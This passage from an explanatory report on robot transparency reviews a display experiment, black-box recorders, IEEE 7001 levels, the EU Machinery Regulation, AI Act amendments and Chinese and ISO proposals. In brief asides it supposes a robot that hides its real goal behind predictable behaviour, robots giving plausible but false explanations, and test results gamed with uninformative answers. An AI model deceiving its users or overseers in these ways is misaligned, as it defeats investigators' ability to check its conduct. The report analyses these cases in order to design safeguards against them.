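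In *Improving Robot Transparency*, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) tested the viewer on people who had no training with it. Their small tracked robot searches for humans, and its plan has six top-level goals, called drives. In order of priority, they are to sleep, protect the motors, look ahead while moving, detect a human, avoid a collision and roam.

In one experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of the robot, and about half of them saw the display too. In the other, 55 adults watched the real robot at a science centre in Bristol, where the researchers switched the display on for some periods and off for others. Participants described in their own words what the robot was doing, why its lights flashed and what the researcher beside it was doing. A researcher who didn't know which group each participant was in scored the answers from 0 to 6.

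| | Video, no display | Video, display | Real robot, no display | Real robot, display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of descriptions (0 to 6) | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the robot's aim | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Thought the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |

The display nearly doubled accuracy in both experiments, which is a large effect for a diagram that nobody had explained. This may be partly because the labels gave away some answers. "Detect Human", for example, strongly hints at what the robot is for. A display should give such hints, but the result therefore depends on a programmer having named the parts of the plan clearly.

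People with the display still scored little more than half the possible points for accuracy. Many participants, including some with science or engineering degrees, invented purposes for the robot, such as making a 3D map or finding certain colours. At the science centre, the display also raised to 89% the share of people who said they understood the robot's aim. The accuracy score covers more than the aim, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but some people probably felt surer than their answers justified.

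The researchers expected the display to make people less likely to describe the robot in human terms. Instead, video viewers who saw it were more likely to believe the robot was thinking, but the difference at the science centre was not significant. Knowing how a machine chooses its actions evidently doesn't stop people from thinking it has a mind.

The experiments tested the design only with non-experts. Theodorou and colleagues report that the viewer was useful for debugging, but they did not measure whether engineers found faults faster with it. A screen also doesn't help a blind user or someone in another room. The viewer needs a plan with named parts, which a vision-language-action model doesn't have.

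### Separate speech and records

A designer can also provide separate accounts for non-experts and experts. The robot gives the user short spoken answers, while an independent recorder, such as the ethical black box, keeps the data for experts.

This arrangement does much to settle the dispute that Winfield and colleagues report among the drafters of IEEE 7001 over whether a bare log is enough or the robot must also interpret it. Investigators have good reason to distrust an interpretation from the machine they are investigating. But a bare log can be nearly useless to people who don't know how to read it, as the investigators of the staged exoskeleton accident found.

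Logs are also less distinct from interpretations than the dispute suggests. The entry "dishwasherDoor(closed)" is already the perception program's interpretation of a camera image, and somebody decided which sensors to record and how often. Investigators therefore need the data the robot started from, and they should be able to choose their own tools for interpreting it. The robot can still give users its own interpretation, as long as nobody mistakes that for the recorded data.

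Nothing forces separate channels to agree. A robot could give appealing but wrong answers for years while its recorder kept an accurate record, and no one would notice until an accident. To prevent this, the recorder should save every explanation the robot gives, along with the entries it was based on. An engineer can then apply the two checks to a sample of these explanations during routine maintenance.

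### How much a robot should have to explain

Some researchers think the better solution is to change the robot. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021) argue in *Explaining in Time* that a social robot's explanations must describe the process that really produced its actions. They want the robot to be able to give an action's cause, its purpose and the social rules the robot considered.

One example is a patrol robot near Los Angeles that told people not to litter. When a fight broke out nearby, a bystander pressed its buttons to call the police, but the robot made no call and continued its patrol. An honest answer to "Why won't you call the police?" would have to mention the robot's actual task and who has the authority to redirect it. A plausible guess based on its past behaviour would not be enough.

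Arnold and colleagues also point out that a robot may drop an object because it fumbled or because it misheard an instruction and let go. Without an explicit plan to compare with the outcome, nobody can tell which. They cite Rudin, who recommends replacing opaque systems with ones that show how they decide, and Robbins, who argues that people should not use opaque systems for decisions that would be unacceptable without a direct explanation.

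Using readable rules is the best policy for actions that can injure someone, such as closing a door that could trap a hand. It is hard to run a whole robot this way, because nobody can write readable rules for recognising a dishwasher from pixels. People use learned networks for those tasks for that reason.

AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, wins without explaining its moves, and Arnold and colleagues grant that this doesn't make the moves any worse. Similarly, if an opaque learned controller handles cups better than any readable one, an owner may reasonably prefer it, with explanations added afterwards.

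Such explanations need not be deceptive. In the earthquake study, participants also judged an accurate statement that two parts of the building were not connected, a fact the planner had not used. Only 15% objected when one person said it to another, and support was about ten percentage points higher when a robot was explaining. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* notes that one could call such an explanation a lie, since it describes reasoning that never took place. But it passes the prediction check, because the robot would probably have taken another route if the two parts had been connected. An added explanation that passes this check is useful to an owner, but an engineer who wants to repair the controller still has to examine the controller itself.

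A robot can also avoid the problem by doing what people expect. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) describes a planner that weighs the extra work of behaving as expected against the work of explaining. The kitchen robot could follow its owner's plan and fetch the cups first, which takes one extra action but gives the owner nothing to ask about.

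Those who think robots should not explain their actions also argue that explanations can spoil an interaction. Video game designers often hide how computer-controlled characters make decisions. The first release of *Civilization V*, for example, hid the numbers behind other leaders' attitudes so that players would treat them more like people. Technical information may also confuse older users and lead some to reject a companion robot. These are good reasons for a robot not to volunteer explanations, but weaker reasons for it to refuse a request for one, especially after a failure, when people most want to know why.

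Predictable behaviour can be deceptive, too. In another version of the swimming pool story, the robot takes exactly the route Dave expects, so he has no reason to be suspicious, but its real goal is to relax by the pool. An investigator would need the robot's record to discover that goal, so even a robot that explains nothing to its users has to keep a record.

The remaining position is to rely on testing and certification. People ride in lifts without needing explanations because engineers have tested the lifts. Tests also measure how often a robot causes harm, which is what matters most to its owner. If a robot closes a dishwasher 3,000 times under realistic conditions without hurting anyone, an engineer can be 95% confident that the true injury rate is below about one in 1,000.

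Testing a robot under "realistic conditions" is difficult because a test kitchen may never include a toddler who reaches for a spoon. A failure rate doesn't explain a particular accident either. Certification still requires some openness, because certifiers need test evidence and sometimes source code. It can reduce what the robot has to tell its owner, but the maker has to show experts more.

### What openness costs

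An explanation can reveal private information even if the log stays locked. Winfield and colleagues give the example of RoboTED, their fictional talking teddy bear, whose explanations might disclose personal details about the child who owns it. A visitor might ask a care robot why it is going into the bedroom. "To bring Anna her heart medicine" is a true, simple and faithful answer that the visitor may have no right to hear. The robot therefore has to consider who is asking as well as how much they understand. It should mention the medicine to Anna's doctor but tell a stranger only that it is helping someone.

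Experts disagree about whether transparency makes robots less secure. Winfield and colleagues say a lack of transparency is often the first line of defence, whereas Theodorou and colleagues hold that secrecy is no real protection and that a live view of a robot's decisions can help people trace an attack. Both can be right, but about different information. An engineer who can see the robot's goals may notice that someone has tampered with them, but a burglar could exploit a robot that tells anyone who asks which phrases make it unlock the front door.

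The connection that carries the information is itself a risk. The robot in Wortham and colleagues' experiments sent its decisions to a computer over Wi-Fi, and the same connection also accepted commands. That is convenient in a laboratory, but in a home, anyone who broke into the connection to read the decisions might also be able to control the robot. A one-way link to the recorder avoids this. Theodorou and colleagues warn that companies and governments could use the stored data to build profiles of users, so access rules have to apply to the manufacturer as well as outsiders.

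Manufacturers also have a commercial reason for secrecy, because source code, training data and a copy of the network could all be valuable to a competitor. A robot's spoken answer about a closed dishwasher reveals almost none of this, so trade secrets are a poor reason to deny owners explanations. They are a bigger obstacle to inspection, because an investigator may need the network itself to rerun a decision. The manufacturer can let the investigator run it on a secure computer without taking a copy. But if the manufacturer also controls that computer, the investigator has to trust that it is running the same network that was in the robot. An independent body could hold a sealed copy of each version to remove that doubt.

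## Standards and laws on explaining robots and opening them to inspection

A manufacturer that wants to keep its code and data secret will probably do so unless a customer or a law requires otherwise. The IEEE 7001 standard has the most detailed requirements, but it is voluntary. The European Union's new rules for machinery are binding, and they require that operators be told what a machine is going to do and why. However, the rules include no test of whether the stated reason is true, and they give only public authorities access to the machine's safety records.

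### The levels in IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001 grades a system from 0 (no transparency) to 5, with a separate grade for each of the five groups of people it distinguishes. For each level, an assessor checks whether a particular property is present. Winfield and colleagues give shortened versions of the 2021 draft's levels for two of the groups, as they apply to robots:

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
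|---|---|---|
| 1 | a manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | a device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | the manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | a time-stamped log of sensor readings, user commands and motor outputs |
| 3 | a "why did you just do that?" function | the same log, in a standard format, with the robot's high-level decisions |
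| 4 | a "what would you do if…?" function | the reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | not defined | tools for viewing the log |

The published standard may differ from the draft in places. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes five levels for every group, but the draft left the fifth level for users empty.

The investigators' levels build on one another, so a robot at level 4 must also have everything in the rows above. The users' levels don't, so a robot could answer "why" questions without coming with a simulation. The groups are also independent, so a robot could explain itself very well to its owner and keep no log.

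The kitchen robot's log would meet the main requirement of level 4 for investigators if it included the entry about the closed door and the empty gripper. Without that entry, it could reach level 3 at most. The investigators of the staged exoskeleton accident lacked level 5 when they asked for a tool to plot the data.

The drafters set level 1 at roughly what they expected of a well-designed robot and the higher levels above normal practice. In 2021 they thought "why" and "what if" functions were beyond the state of the art. Research robots can now answer "why" questions, so the difficulty now is getting the answers right.

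To comply with the standard, a system has to reach only level 1 for one group, so a robot with a good manual and nothing else would qualify. Winfield and colleagues warn that claiming compliance without stating the levels would be misleading, and want makers to state the level for each group. The level a robot needs depends on the harm it could do, which the maker should work out in an ethical risk assessment.

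### A vacuum cleaner for hospitals

Winfield and colleagues show how a company might choose its levels with an invented manufacturer, nextVac, which makes household robot vacuum cleaners and wants to sell one to hospitals and care homes. After visiting some of them, it writes down what the new robot must provide:

| Group | Level | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | a manual and an interactive online guide |
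| Public | 1 and 2 | an obviously mechanical design, lights and sounds that signal what the robot is doing, visible sensor positions, and public information about stored data |
| Certifiers | 3 | safety certification, a description of the robot and its testing, and a simulation of it |
| Investigators | 3 | a log that includes high-level decisions but no personal data |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 4 | certified quality management, an ethical risk assessment, ethical governance, and audit trails for all of these |

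The company also has to justify what it leaves out. It omits the "why" function because the robot has only a few behaviours, and it doesn't log reasons, partly because the robot doesn't learn. Leaving out reasons is sensible for this robot, because if the log shows an obstacle on the right and then a left turn, an engineer can look up the rule in the program. The same reasoning wouldn't apply to a vision-language-action model, which has no such rule.

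The specification would be harder to meet than it looks, because Level 3 for investigators requires a log in an existing standard format, and Winfield and colleagues themselves say that no such standard existed for robots in general. The ethical black box specification could provide one, but it is still a draft.

Privacy is another difficulty. Level 3 includes the level 1 recording of the robot's surroundings, and a camera in a hospital would record patients. The company could record distance readings instead. Investigators would then know that something was in the robot's way, but perhaps not that it was a person's foot.

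The paper also grades RoboTED, the fictional talking teddy bear, after its designers have added a data recorder. The bear gets levels 1 and 2 for users because it comes with a manual and an online guide, and its ability to hold a conversation does not raise its grade.

Both of these products are fictional, and published assessments of real robots are hard to find, probably because nobody has to use the standard. Cost is not the obstacle, since the IEEE Standards Association offers the document free of charge (*IEEE 7001-2021*, 2022). Researchers do refer to the standard. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), for example, describes it as a way to assess an existing system or set requirements for a new one.

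### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements that machines must meet before they are sold in the EU. It takes effect on 20 January 2027 and replaces an older directive, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

Annex III of the regulation sets requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, the maker must adapt such a machine to respond to people appropriately, for example in words or gestures, and to tell operators about its plans in terms they can understand, such as "what it is going to do and why". The kitchen robot's sentence about the closed dishwasher and its full hands is an example of such communication.

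The duty covers only planned actions, so a robot that drops a cup doesn't have to explain the accident afterwards, although people want explanations most after a failure. The IEEE levels for users, by contrast, cover past and hypothetical actions but not announcements of the robot's next action.

Only operators are entitled to the information. The regulation defines operators as people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine. An owner who gives the robot instructions probably qualifies, but a visitor or a patient in the next bed does not. The regulation calls anyone in a machine's danger zone an "exposed person", but doesn't use that term in this requirement.

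The duty is also one of several ergonomic principles that a maker must take into account to reduce operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress, so a maker could argue that its robot causes no stress and has nothing to explain. Annex III also allows for requirements that the state of the art makes impossible to meet in full, but the maker must still come as close as it can. The maker of a vision-language-action model might well rely on this allowance for the requirement to explain "why".

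Annex III also requires these machines to record data on the safety-related decisions of their software-based safety systems and keep the data for a year. If the kitchen robot has a separate program that detects hands and stops the dishwasher door, this record should cover the program's decisions. It would probably not cover the robot's choice to go to the dishwasher before the table.

Other requirements apply to machines whether or not they learn, and would help an investigator who needs to know which software was running:

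- The machine must be able to identify the installed software that it needs to operate safely.
- It must collect evidence of any change to its software or configuration.
- A log of interventions and of new versions of safety software must be available for five years after each upload.

Experts also examine some products before they are sold. A European Parliament summary lists self-evolving safety components that use machine learning among the products that a third party must assess for conformity.

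The regulation's list of definitions does not include "self-evolving", so it is unclear which robots the special requirements cover. A robot that keeps learning in its owner's kitchen easily fits the term, but one whose maker trained its network and then froze it before the sale may not. In the recitals, the European Union refers to machinery that can learn to perform new actions, which fits the first robot better but does not settle the question.

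Home robots may fall outside the regulation altogether. It excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. The regulation would probably cover NextVac's hospital cleaner but not its household model. A regulator or court may have to decide whether a humanoid that loads the dishwasher is a household appliance.

### The EU AI Act after the 2026 amendments

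The EU's AI Act of 2024 has three provisions on explanation and inspection, all for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires a system to log events automatically. Article 13 requires the system's maker to give deployers enough information to interpret its output and use it properly. A deployer is anyone who uses the system professionally, which includes a hospital but not a family at home. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer makes certain decisions about them with the help of such a system.

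In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* removed high-risk AI in machinery from most of the AI Act, including all three of these articles. Until then, a robot with high-risk AI could have fallen under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, and the amendments were meant to avoid that overlap.

The European Commission must now write equivalent requirements into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* lists what the Commission has to carry over, which includes logging, information for deployers and the reporting of serious incidents, but not the right to an explanation. EUROGIP notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

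The omission makes little difference to robot owners. Article 86 covers decisions with legal or similarly serious effects in fields such as recruitment and credit, so it gives an owner no right to an explanation of why a robot dropped a cup. Someone who is turned down for a job after an interview with a robot might be able to use it. The employer would then explain the system's part in the decision and the main reasons for the outcome.

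The dates now differ by type of robot:

| Date | What starts to apply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | a talking robot in a shop |
| 20 January 2027 | the Machinery Regulation | a hospital cleaning robot |
| 2 December 2027 | high-risk rules for listed uses, such as recruitment | a robot that interviews job applicants |
| 2 August 2028 | high-risk rules for AI in products such as medical devices and toys | a care robot sold as a medical device |
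| by 2 August 2028 | the new AI requirements for machinery | a warehouse robot with a learned safety system |

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the duty in the first row already applies. The amendments did not postpone Article 86, but they postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so the article may have no practical effect before December 2027.

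Makers also lack technical standards that specify what a sufficient log contains. By October 2026, European standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's continually updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

### China's plans and the ISO standard

In early December 2026, China's industry ministry asked for public comment on a proposal to develop a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots. The proposal is mainly about emotional dependence and privacy (Global Times, 2026). Whenever a humanoid is on, it would have to make clear that it is a robot, and it could not encourage users to depend on it emotionally. Users would be able to turn off a robot's emotional mode with one touch.

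This is close to the fourth of the British principles of robotics, that a robot's machine nature should be transparent. It would apply to a fast-growing industry. China expected to produce more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026. The reported proposal covers algorithms and accountability in general terms but includes no duty to explain an action or log decisions.

Its privacy rules could even make inspection harder. Companies would have to delete data within set time limits and irreversibly erase everything on a robot when they scrap it. That protects the people the robot has recorded, but a company could also erase evidence by scrapping a robot soon after an accident. The final standard would need an exception for robots under investigation.

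Each robot would also need a unique, tamper-proof identifier, and China has already started to assign them. By May 2026, a national platform had given identity codes to more than 28,000 humanoids of over 200 models, according to Global Times. Each code stays with its robot from manufacture to disposal. Investigators can use the code to find the robot's manufacturer and maintenance history, but it does not record what the robot sensed or decided.

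The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is developing ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for robots that have to balance. It covers industrial robots that would fall over without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. According to ZDNet Korea (2026), more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part, and they aim to publish it around May 2028. Their main concern is that a robot could fall on somebody when its power or control system fails. The published plans include no requirement for robots to explain their actions or keep a log, though an investigator would need a log to find out why a robot fell.

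### No test of accuracy

The rules differ in what they require for the two audiences:

| Rule | Binding | Explanation for non-experts | Inspection by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7001 | no | yes, at the higher levels | yes |
| EU Machinery Regulation | from January 2027 | yes, of planned actions, for operators | yes, by national authorities |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | from December 2027 or August 2028 | only of certain decisions about people | yes |
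| China's proposed ethics standard | if adopted | no | no, only an identity code |
| ISO 25785-1 | no | no | no |

None of these standards and laws sets a standard of accuracy for a robot's spoken explanations. The Machinery Regulation requires the communication to be comprehensible, but "I am going to the dishwasher first to save battery" is comprehensible even if a language model made it up. An authority could argue that an invented reason is not the "why" that the regulation refers to, but it would have no agreed test to apply.

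IEEE 7001 is stricter, because its definition of transparency excludes false or deceptive information. But the draft's level 3 requires only a "why" function that provides an explanation, and sets no limit on errors. About one in 14 of HEXAR's answers contained a false statement. It isn't clear whether an assessor should pass a robot with that error rate.

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, but a program that only explains the robot's actions may not be high-risk. The law firm White & Case explains in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that systems that only assist users do not automatically count as safety components if their failure poses no risk to health or safety. A false explanation from a medication robot could pose such a risk, but one about the dishwasher probably would not.

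A regulator could base a test on the one that HEXAR's developers used. The robot's maker would stage faults with known causes, ask the robot about them, and publish how often its answers were false and how often they left out the real cause. If only false answers counted, the maker could do well on the test by having the robot give true but uninformative answers, such as "I am working on your request."

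This test works only if the tester knows the real cause, which is much easier to find in a modular robot than in one run by a single learned network. For a learned network, the rule could allow the robot to make only the kinds of statement that the maker has checked by changing the images or the reasoning trace and seeing whether the movement changes.

### Access to the records

Under the Machinery Regulation, the record of safety decisions is kept "exclusively" to show that the machine meets the requirements, after a reasoned request from a national authority. This provision gives no access to the owner, an injured person or an independent investigator. An authority could use the data to check whether the hand detector met the safety rules, but the person whose hand was in the door would have to get the same data some other way.

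A court may order a company to disclose evidence, as the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive allows. But a court can't obtain data that no longer exist. In the Miami case, the plaintiffs got the car's computers back about five years after the crash. A company that kept such a record only for the required year could have deleted it long before then. The regulation also doesn't require a copy outside the manufacturer's control.

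It is also unclear what counts as data on a neural network's decision. A maker might save only the network's output, such as "doorway clear", and an investigator could not tell from that why the network missed a hand. The Commission could settle this in the requirements it must write by August 2028. If makers had to keep the exact images and the version of the network, investigators could rerun the network on those images.
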